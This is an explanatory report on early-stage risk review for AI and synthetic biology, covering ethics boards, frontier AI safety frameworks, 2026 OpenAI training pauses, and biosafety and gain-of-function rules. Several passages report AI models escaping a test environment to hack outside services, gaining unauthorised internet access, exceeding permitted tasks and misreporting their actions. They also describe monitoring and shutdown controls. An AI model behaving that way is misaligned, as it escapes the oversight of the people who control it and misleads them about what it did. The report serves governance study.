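They suggest that a board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess the risks of particular systems, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. A board that only oversees releases sees each product when it is nearly finished, but one that advises on research priorities, or decides whether a proposed project would violate a company principle, can step in at the design stage, before anyone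 builds anything. The whistleblower role could also help an engineer who objects to a plan at this stage, as long as staff know about the board and trust it.

The main choice of legal structure is between an outside body with a contract and a group of employees. An outside body is more independent, and its contract can make its decisions legally binding. Employees can get information and understand how the company works much more easily, but managers can disband their group at any time, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unpopular. I think access to information matters more for design-stage review, because an outside panel usually depends on the company to tell it what is going on, and an early plan may exist only in a few engineers' heads.

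Schuett and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which some board members join particular teams or attend their meetings. This seems especially useful early on, because the reviewers would hear about ideas before anyone fills in a form.

The resources a review team needs are mainly money, information and outside expertise. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what can appear on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year. Meta paid this into a trust several years in advance so that the company couldn't use the money as leverage. Information is harder to secure. A company can delay it, slant it in its own favour, or bury the important part in a long document, perhaps without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues recommend using several sources and cross-checking anything important.

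### Who sits on it

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law. A wider panel adds specialists in fields such as privacy and human rights.

Other organisations use a narrower mix. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of them at organisations with some kind of algorithm review board. One health organisation required its board to include at least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and brought in others, such as a health equity expert, when needed. The two finance boards in the study consisted of model risk officers, who consulted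 data scientists when necessary.

Each field notices different things:

| Field | What it contributes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and data science | What the system can do, what went into it, and how hard it would be to change | Harm from a system that works exactly as its makers intended |
| Security | How somebody could attack or misuse it | Harm to ordinary users when there is no attacker |
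| Law | Which rules apply and who would be liable | Harm that is perfectly legal |
| Biology or medicine | What a mistake would do to a patient or an ecosystem | How the product will behave in the hands of people without their training |
| Social science | How people will actually use it, and which groups will suffer most from its errors | Whether a proposed fix is technically possible |

The right-hand column is an informed guess, since neither Hadley and colleagues nor Microsoft tested what each profession overlooks. With Smart Impression, for example, an engineer would measure how often the drafts were wrong, and a lawyer would ask who was responsible for the errors. It would probably take a social scientist, or a radiologist who has worked night shifts, to ask whether people would keep reading the drafts after the first few hundred.

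A team with all five fields can still leave out the people the product will affect. The Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* describes a typical board as including community representatives. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, only the government board lists members from outside organizations, and those members came from industry and nonprofits.

Members also need time. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from them because the board came second to their main jobs. Schuett and colleagues found that one outside board, at the police equipment company Axon, had only two official meetings a year. A board like that can comment on general policy, but it can't follow a project from gate to gate. Schuett and colleagues expect senior members to get more attention from executives, which matters most when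 a board can only advise, but they note that junior people often do the actual work.

### Advice, delay or veto

Decision rights are the rules about who may advise on a project, delay it, veto it or overrule the reviewers. The eight boards in the RTI study differed widely on this:

| Sector | What the board reviewed | How it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | No power to decide |
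| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decided |
| Health | Projects whose developers asked for a review | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth where the risk was higher | Consensus |

Five of the boards could stop a project and three could not, including the board at the only technology company. One company is weak evidence about a whole industry, and Hadley and colleagues chose their interviewees deliberately instead of at random. But finance and health had strong regulatory cultures long before they had AI, so their boards could fit into an existing system that already gave weight to a reviewer's refusal.

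An advisory team gives its opinion, and somebody else decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Project teams have little reason to hide things from reviewers who can't stop them, but leaders can ignore the advice. Interviewees also told Hadley and colleagues that it was hard to hold anyone responsible where the board had no power to decide. An advisory team works best if leaders have to reply in writing, because then they can't ignore the advice quietly.

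Reviewers with the power to delay can pause a project while someone runs a test or finds a specialist. This power suits the design stage particularly well, because a delay of a few weeks does little harm before anyone has hired a team or booked computing time. Just before a launch, reviewers will come under pressure not to use it. A delay is also temporary, so a project team that expects approval can simply wait.

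A veto is the strongest power a review team can have, but Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An internal board's veto therefore lasts only as long as the company's leaders respect it. An outside board can bind the company by contract, but the company can still break the contract and pay the penalty. The only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on social media posts, not product design.

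Boards without legal power can still publish their objections or resign in protest, but neither works very well at the design stage, because the plan is usually confidential and it's hard to stir up public opposition to a product people don't know about.

A board's voting rules can let one member block a project, if approval must be unanimous, or let it proceed, if the board must be unanimous to block it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs too large a majority or too many members present, and that it can't respond to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks. They also suggest that the company's directors should need the same voting majority to override a veto as the board had.

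For most early plans, the power to delay, combined with a written decision by a named executive, would probably do nearly as much good as a veto and antagonize fewer project teams. A veto is justified mainly for steps that nobody can undo.

A stronger review team may also lead engineers to check their own work less carefully, because they expect the reviewers to catch any problem. Schuett and colleagues raise this concern about boards that help with risk assessments, and they suggest being clear about what the board will and won't check.

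### Are mixed teams too slow?

People often object that a committee of engineers, lawyers and social scientists will be slow and that its members will misunderstand one another. The Alan Turing Institute lists slower development and higher costs among the limitations of review boards. In the RTI study, seven of the 17 interviewees named extra bureaucracy as a challenge and five mentioned the scale or speed of the work.

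Review times varied widely. At one finance organisation, low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took between two weeks and a month. At one health organisation, the full review of a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. This suggests that delays come more from the stakes and the number of checkpoints than from the mix of professions. But the study did not compare mixed teams with single-field teams, so it can't confirm this.

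Some boards have found ways to save time. Four interviewees described boards that did most of their work asynchronously, reading documents and technical reports and meeting only when necessary. One board used to require every developer to present a report in person, but stopped because scheduling the presentations was a burden. Some of the larger boards, with a dozen or more members, assigned each review to three or four people.

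Shared templates speed up reviews and reduce misunderstanding because everyone starts from the same facts in the same order. Microsoft built an internal tool that puts the requirements of its Responsible AI Standard into a single workflow, and its network of champions helps product teams prepare for meetings with the experts. Microsoft says the tool reduces unnecessary work but gives no figures for time saved.

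Even with a template, someone has to explain to programmers what the legal phrases mean. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied this at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Before the developers met, Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, turned the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act into 14 requirements and went through them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the requirements. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did to meet each one and what else they could do, then ranked the ideas together by impact and effort. The resulting actions became tickets in the company's usual project-management software, alongside the developers' other work.

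The workshop was most successful where the law required something the developers already wanted. For example, the Act requires logging, and the engineers wanted to trace what had gone wrong when a customer reported an error, so one system could do both jobs. The company was already doing what some other requirements called for. But the developers rated technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit, because they thought these mainly served auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that developers are likely to treat requirements like these as box-ticking. This is a problem for design-stage review, which depends heavily on people writing down risks and decisions before there is any product to improve.

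The small study covered one company that was already keen on governance and followed the results for only eight weeks. The participants also knew that the person running the workshop was a colleague with a stake in its success. The workshop brought together law and software development, a much narrower mix than a full review team. Still, the study shows fairly clearly how much work translating between the two fields takes. Even after the preparation, one participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Jarvers had previously done this "bridging work" alone, and earlier research that the paper cites links such work to frustration and burnout. A company that depends on one translator could lose the ability to hold these conversations when that person leaves.

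Translation doesn't give developers more time, either. After the workshop, several developers said they saw governance more favourably, and one thought of it as less of a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for limited time and resources.

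## How do generative AI developers build review into training and release?

The companies that build the most advanced generative AI review their own models under safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company promises not to release it until its protections are good enough.

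Microsoft's reviewers sort products largely by what people will use them for, while safety frameworks start from what a model can do, because customers will use a general-purpose model in ways its makers never planned.

A developer first trains a base model to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. It then trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Staff may use the trained model inside the company for a while before any customer sees it.

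### OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is now in its second version, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it again. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds:

| Capability | High | Critical |
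|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
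| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and can trace a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. These thresholds exclude many risks. A chatbot that panders to vulnerable users wouldn't cross any of them, and in 2025 OpenAI moved political persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework to handle it under other policies.

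When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. Until deployment, the model needs only security controls, mainly to prevent theft. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The likely reason is that a High model does most of its harm through outside users, while a Critical model could do harm from inside the company, because an employee misuses it or because it acts against its makers' wishes. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because a model that is High in that category needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

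In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet specified safeguards for models at the Critical level. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

A review begins with automated tests. The testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since a determined criminal would try to get around refusals. They decide in advance what score would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. People often learn to get more out of a model after its release, so OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

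The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study by outside specialists. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a second report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for deployment.

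The group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, the company gave the committee the power in 2024 to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve what the company does, including the power to halt a release.

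Two provisions in the framework favour speed. The advisory group has to try to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI may also lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If two companies had the same provision, each could cite the other's releases as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

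However, OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on sensitive information. That should make it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The harm occurred during testing, so a review just before release couldn't have prevented it.

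OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the hacking, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and see how the models behaved. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Work on existing products continued. OpenAI gave no date for resuming the largest run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls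 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The framework's wording seems to call for a complete halt to a Critical model's development until OpenAI has written its Critical standard. OpenAI applied it more loosely, setting stronger security requirements as it went along, letting the Astra work that met them continue, and keeping "a significant number" of other Astra workloads paused. In its defence, the evidence was still preliminary in August. But the company had expected to rewrite its rules before any model got this far, and as of 18 August it had only promised a new version.

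OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. The Critical finding slowed OpenAI down and led to stronger safeguards, but the framework never ruled out releasing a Critical model.

The August changes also let people stop work much faster. Automated monitors now watch training and testing in which the most capable models use tools, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of their finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is unusual in product development and probably right for this kind of risk. It also lets on-call staff delay work,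 a power the advisory group doesn't formally have.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

In September OpenAI stopped work again after a research model in training got limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

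On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Her reasons concerned how the model behaved in tests, not the capability thresholds, so a developer that tested only for dangerous abilities could have released it.

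OpenAI's decision to pull Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a late review can stop a launch there, but it may not have cost the company much. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who welcomed the decision, points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the same base model for more RL training. Product managers would call this recycling a project, which is a much easier decision than killing one.

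### Safety cases and stages

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models.

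Under the safety principles OpenAI has proposed for frontier AI training, the reviewers would be senior managers, each with a veto: the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist (IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of the training run would also be held accountable for its safety case and any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

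These proposals address many of the usual weaknesses of internal review. A head of safety with a veto can do more than an advisory group, and tying the safety case to a research manager's own appraisal gives that manager a reason to care about it. But all three reviewers work in senior management, and at least two are responsible for research. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't concentrated at one level. He also doubts that the full list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

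OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be harder to build for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, filled part of that gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the main protection is keeping the model in isolated environments without access to the live internet. Once staff start using it, the model may have access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. Isolation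 then offers little protection, so OpenAI relies more on behavioural tests and close monitoring. External deployment brings a large number of users and the risk that customers will misuse the model.

For the most urgent cases there is also a "Control Room", which, IT之家 reports, can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on research teams building their own off switches.

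An earlier episode suggests that internal use deserves its own review gate. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff with limited, monitored access saw unwanted behaviour that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. This worked because access was limited and monitored, and it is close to the sequence of small, correctable steps that Collingridge recommended.

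### Who decided?

On paper, the advisory group recommends, leaders decide and the board's committee oversees. It is much less clear what happened in any of the 2026 decisions.

OpenAI's announcement of the August pause says only that "we" slowed down. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, explained the changes at the press briefing, and Jain later gave the reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. They are presumably close to the decisions but may not have made them. The company's statement and the reports by Forlini and Rai don't say what the advisory group recommended, whether any leader objected, or whether the board's committee used its power to delay. They also don't show whether the leaders would have made the same choices if no outsider had known about the July hacking.

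The company's explanation is also a little inconsistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its written announcement lists the incident first of the two developments that prompted them.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements giving more access to four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, from unreleased models and training data to the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The tasks cover models and safeguards but not how managers reach decisions, so the evaluators may find that a safeguard is weak without learning who decided it was good enough.

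Evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. As a useful safeguard, Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices but argues the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

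California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and speed before safety. If the case gets far enough, the state could ask for internal records, and the court might learn more about OpenAI's review practices.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

At Google DeepMind, review begins when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that warns of a possibly dangerous capability. The company then draws up a response plan, which corporate bodies review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the policy as listing the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, joined by "and/or". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Approval by a council is stronger than advice,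 and the Trust & Compliance Council is part of the parent company, outside the AI laboratory. But "and/or" lets the company choose which body reviews a plan, and the review comes after training has produced the capability. Refusing a plan would presumably hold up the model, but the quoted rule doesn't explicitly give the councils the power to stop training.

Anthropic also ties its reviews to thresholds, but it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy and checks that the right safeguards are in place, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic just made it harder for AI to go rogue* (2024). By 2025 the company had also set up an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, and high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps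 to choose the board. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the most important recent delay himself in November 2026. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited staff use of another while tests continued. As with OpenAI, it's hard to tell from outside whether the officer, the council or the chief executive was decisive in holding models back.

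OpenAI has published more about its process than the other two developers, partly because more went wrong there, so its process is easier to describe. This doesn't mean its reviewers are better or worse than theirs.

The basic pattern of safety frameworks predates all of these events. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all of them set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. They typically called for tests during training and both before and after deployment. At that stage the developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

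### What the law requires, and when

The EU's Code of Practice calls for the earliest review. Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the Code assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as a stage of development or an amount of computing used, and carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Well-chosen trigger points would catch a dangerous capability partway through training, but a company that set them late would catch it only shortly before release and could still argue that it had followed the Code.

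OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its published account of its regulatory compliance, is vague about when the company assesses risk. It says that assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, which commits the company to nothing in particular. The document is a public summary, however, and the fuller version that the EU's AI Office receives may be firmer.

The same document sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might stop holding. Those conditions give reviewers at the next gate something specific to check.

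California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. From these documents, the public can learn how a company says it reviews models and what it found in each case, but not whether anyone questioned the plan for a model two years before its release.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls California's SB 53 a "critical first step". Under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort through incident reports. They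 also want the state to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, without which it could do little to verify the companies' evidence. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, although they completed this work beforehand.

### How early is early enough?

Nearly all of these reviews apply to a model that already exists, at least in part. OpenAI's capability tests require a model, and its safety cases cover reinforcement learning, by which time the company has collected the data, paid for pretraining and chosen what the model is supposed to be good at. OpenAI can start on safeguards earlier, when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it applies the rules for Critical models to those it forecasts will become Critical. But the framework directs reviewers to ask only what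 protection a model needs, not whether anyone should train it.

Developers have a reasonable excuse for waiting for test results before they review a model. They often can't predict what it will be able to do, and a review of something nobody can measure easily turns into guesswork. Waiting is the obvious answer to Collingridge's dilemma if a mistake is still easy to undo when the results arrive.

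Some mistakes are hard to correct late in development. Deep Ignorance found that removing dangerous biology from the training data gave better protection than safeguards added later, and a developer can do this only before pretraining. A company that waits for a finished model to fail a biology test would have to pretrain again to get that protection. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were more like those in the Alignment Pretraining study, where later training could improve a model's behaviour, so a late review was probably early enough to catch them.

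Some models' purposes are also clear from the start. OpenAI writes about its "cyber models", which now need its strictest security. Reviewers can foresee without test scores that a model trained for cybersecurity might also be good at attacks, so they could discuss its purpose, its training tasks and who should have access to it before training begins.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety team under Glaese, whose job now covers both research and safety. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. The engineers will probably hear about plans sooner, but they now report to someone responsible for the research they are supposed to question, which fits poorly with the separation of roles in the EU Code's Commitment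 8.

Anthropic has safety and security standards that it must meet even earlier, before it begins pretraining a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had raised these standards and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

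A six-week delay doesn't necessarily change the model itself, but another part of the announcement is closer to design-stage review. Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, including how safe they are and how easily people could monitor the resulting models. If an advance would make a model's reasoning impossible to follow, reviewers could reject it before any model depended on it. Neither Mathur nor Sambad English reports an advance that failed this assessment, so it's too soon to say how strict it is.

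Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait gives researchers time to examine the model before it can affect its successor, though two weeks isn't long to find a fault that the usual tests have missed. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

He has also called for laws that would require companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training if the risk is unacceptable. This would create a legal check before pretraining, which neither the EU Code nor SB 53 clearly does. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, so they would establish whether a company can control the model but leave the company to decide whether it should be built.

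## How is risk reviewed before synthetic biology work begins?

For about half a century, biologists have reviewed experiments before starting them. At most American universities, a researcher who wants to put new DNA into a living organism has to tell a committee, and for riskier experiments the committee must approve the plan first. The committee sees the plan before the organism exists, so its review comes at an earlier stage than nearly all the reviews in AI developers' safety frameworks.

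### From Asilomar to the biosafety committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried they might create a harmful microbe by accident. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

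They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if scientists matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers deliberately left out weapons and most of the wider ethical questions, so participants settled how to do the work safely with little discussion of its purpose.

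The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Collingridge would probably have approved of starting with strict limits, since it is much easier to relax them for a handful of laboratories than to tighten loose ones later.

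Under the guidelines, each institution needs a biosafety committee of at least five people who can judge the danger to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members may not review their own projects.

The committee asks where the DNA comes from, what it will do in its new host, whether the organism could infect people or survive outside, which of four containment levels it needs, and how staff would respond to a spill. The answers determine how much review a project gets. Some experiments are exempt, others need only a notice to the committee, and riskier ones need its approval before they start. According to NIH (2026), a committee can't currently lower a project's containment level unless NIH agrees.

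### How good are the committees?

In the best-known outside check, the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees in 2004 for the minutes of their meetings. Many sent nothing useful, and some had barely met. The group was not neutral, and a committee that keeps poor minutes may still review carefully. But in 2007 the group's requests for records revealed that a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University had caught brucellosis the year before and that the university had broken federal rules by not reporting it. The government suspended the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

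The committees' limited independence is a less dramatic problem. Most members work alongside the people whose experiments they review, and may soon need approval for their own. Two outsiders on a committee of twelve can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the other ten members.

NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines altogether. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on a draft policy until 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Several of the changes would make it easier to see how well a committee works:

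| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Committee membership | The institution sends NIH an update every year | The institution keeps a current list on its website |
| Minutes | No compulsory template | Compulsory template |
| Incident reports | The public can request those sent to NIH under freedom of information law | The institution posts all of them online, including minor ones |
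| Who can approve | The committee | One member, or a few, for listed types of lower-risk work |
| What counts | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Also natural pathogens and toxins, but no longer modified plants |

Letting one member approve routine work should leave the committee more time for difficult cases. That helps only if the list of lower-risk work is right, because only one member would review a riskier project listed there by mistake.

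The change in scope may matter more. The draft covers laboratory research with a known or potential risk to human health, so it could exclude a modified microbe that is harmless to people but might upset an ecosystem. The OECD puts this kind of harm high among synthetic biology's risks. Other federal agencies regulate releases into the environment, but they usually see a project much later, when someone wants to plant or sell a product.

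### Research that others could misuse

Biosafety committees mainly look for accident risks. Dual-use research needs a different kind of review because, although its aims are good, others could use its results to cause harm even when the experiment goes exactly to plan.

The US government issued dual-use policies in 2012 and 2014, and guidance in 2017 on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In 2024 it combined them into one policy, due to start on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which changes a microbe in ways that could make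 it more harmful or help it spread.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in countries the government lists as a concern. Research that only might turn out to be dangerous can still get funding after a review:

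| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying for a grant | The lead researcher | States in writing whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Before applying, if it could | The researcher and a review group at the institution | Make an initial analysis of risks and benefits |
| While an agency considers funding it | The same people | Write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous |
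| Before the agency decides | A single federal review body | Recommends whether to fund the work, normally within 90 days |
| During the work | The institution's review group | Checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan |

If the research might have crossed the threshold at any point, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

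This is a design-stage gate, since the first two steps come before anyone applies for funding. The older policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. Reviewers now have to ask what an experiment might produce, whatever organism it starts from. This should catch dangerous projects that use obscure microbes, but it makes the outcome of a review much less predictable. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a guide for the law firm Butler Snow, points out that the outcome depends on distinguishing a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result from a mere potential for one, which will often take scientific judgement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules are worried by the vague wording.

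The researcher applying for the grant makes the first judgement of risk. Microsoft avoids asking product teams to rate their own risk, and researchers have the same incentive as product teams to give a low rating. To counter this, the government threatens penalties for false statements and lets the federal body audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, but doesn't require it to audit any.

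The group that sees a plan first, when it is easiest to change, may also have the narrowest expertise. This is the institution's own group, which needs only five people who know the life sciences. The government encourages but doesn't require institutions to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The federal body must include specialists in ethics, public health, cybersecurity and law enforcement as well as several kinds of biology.

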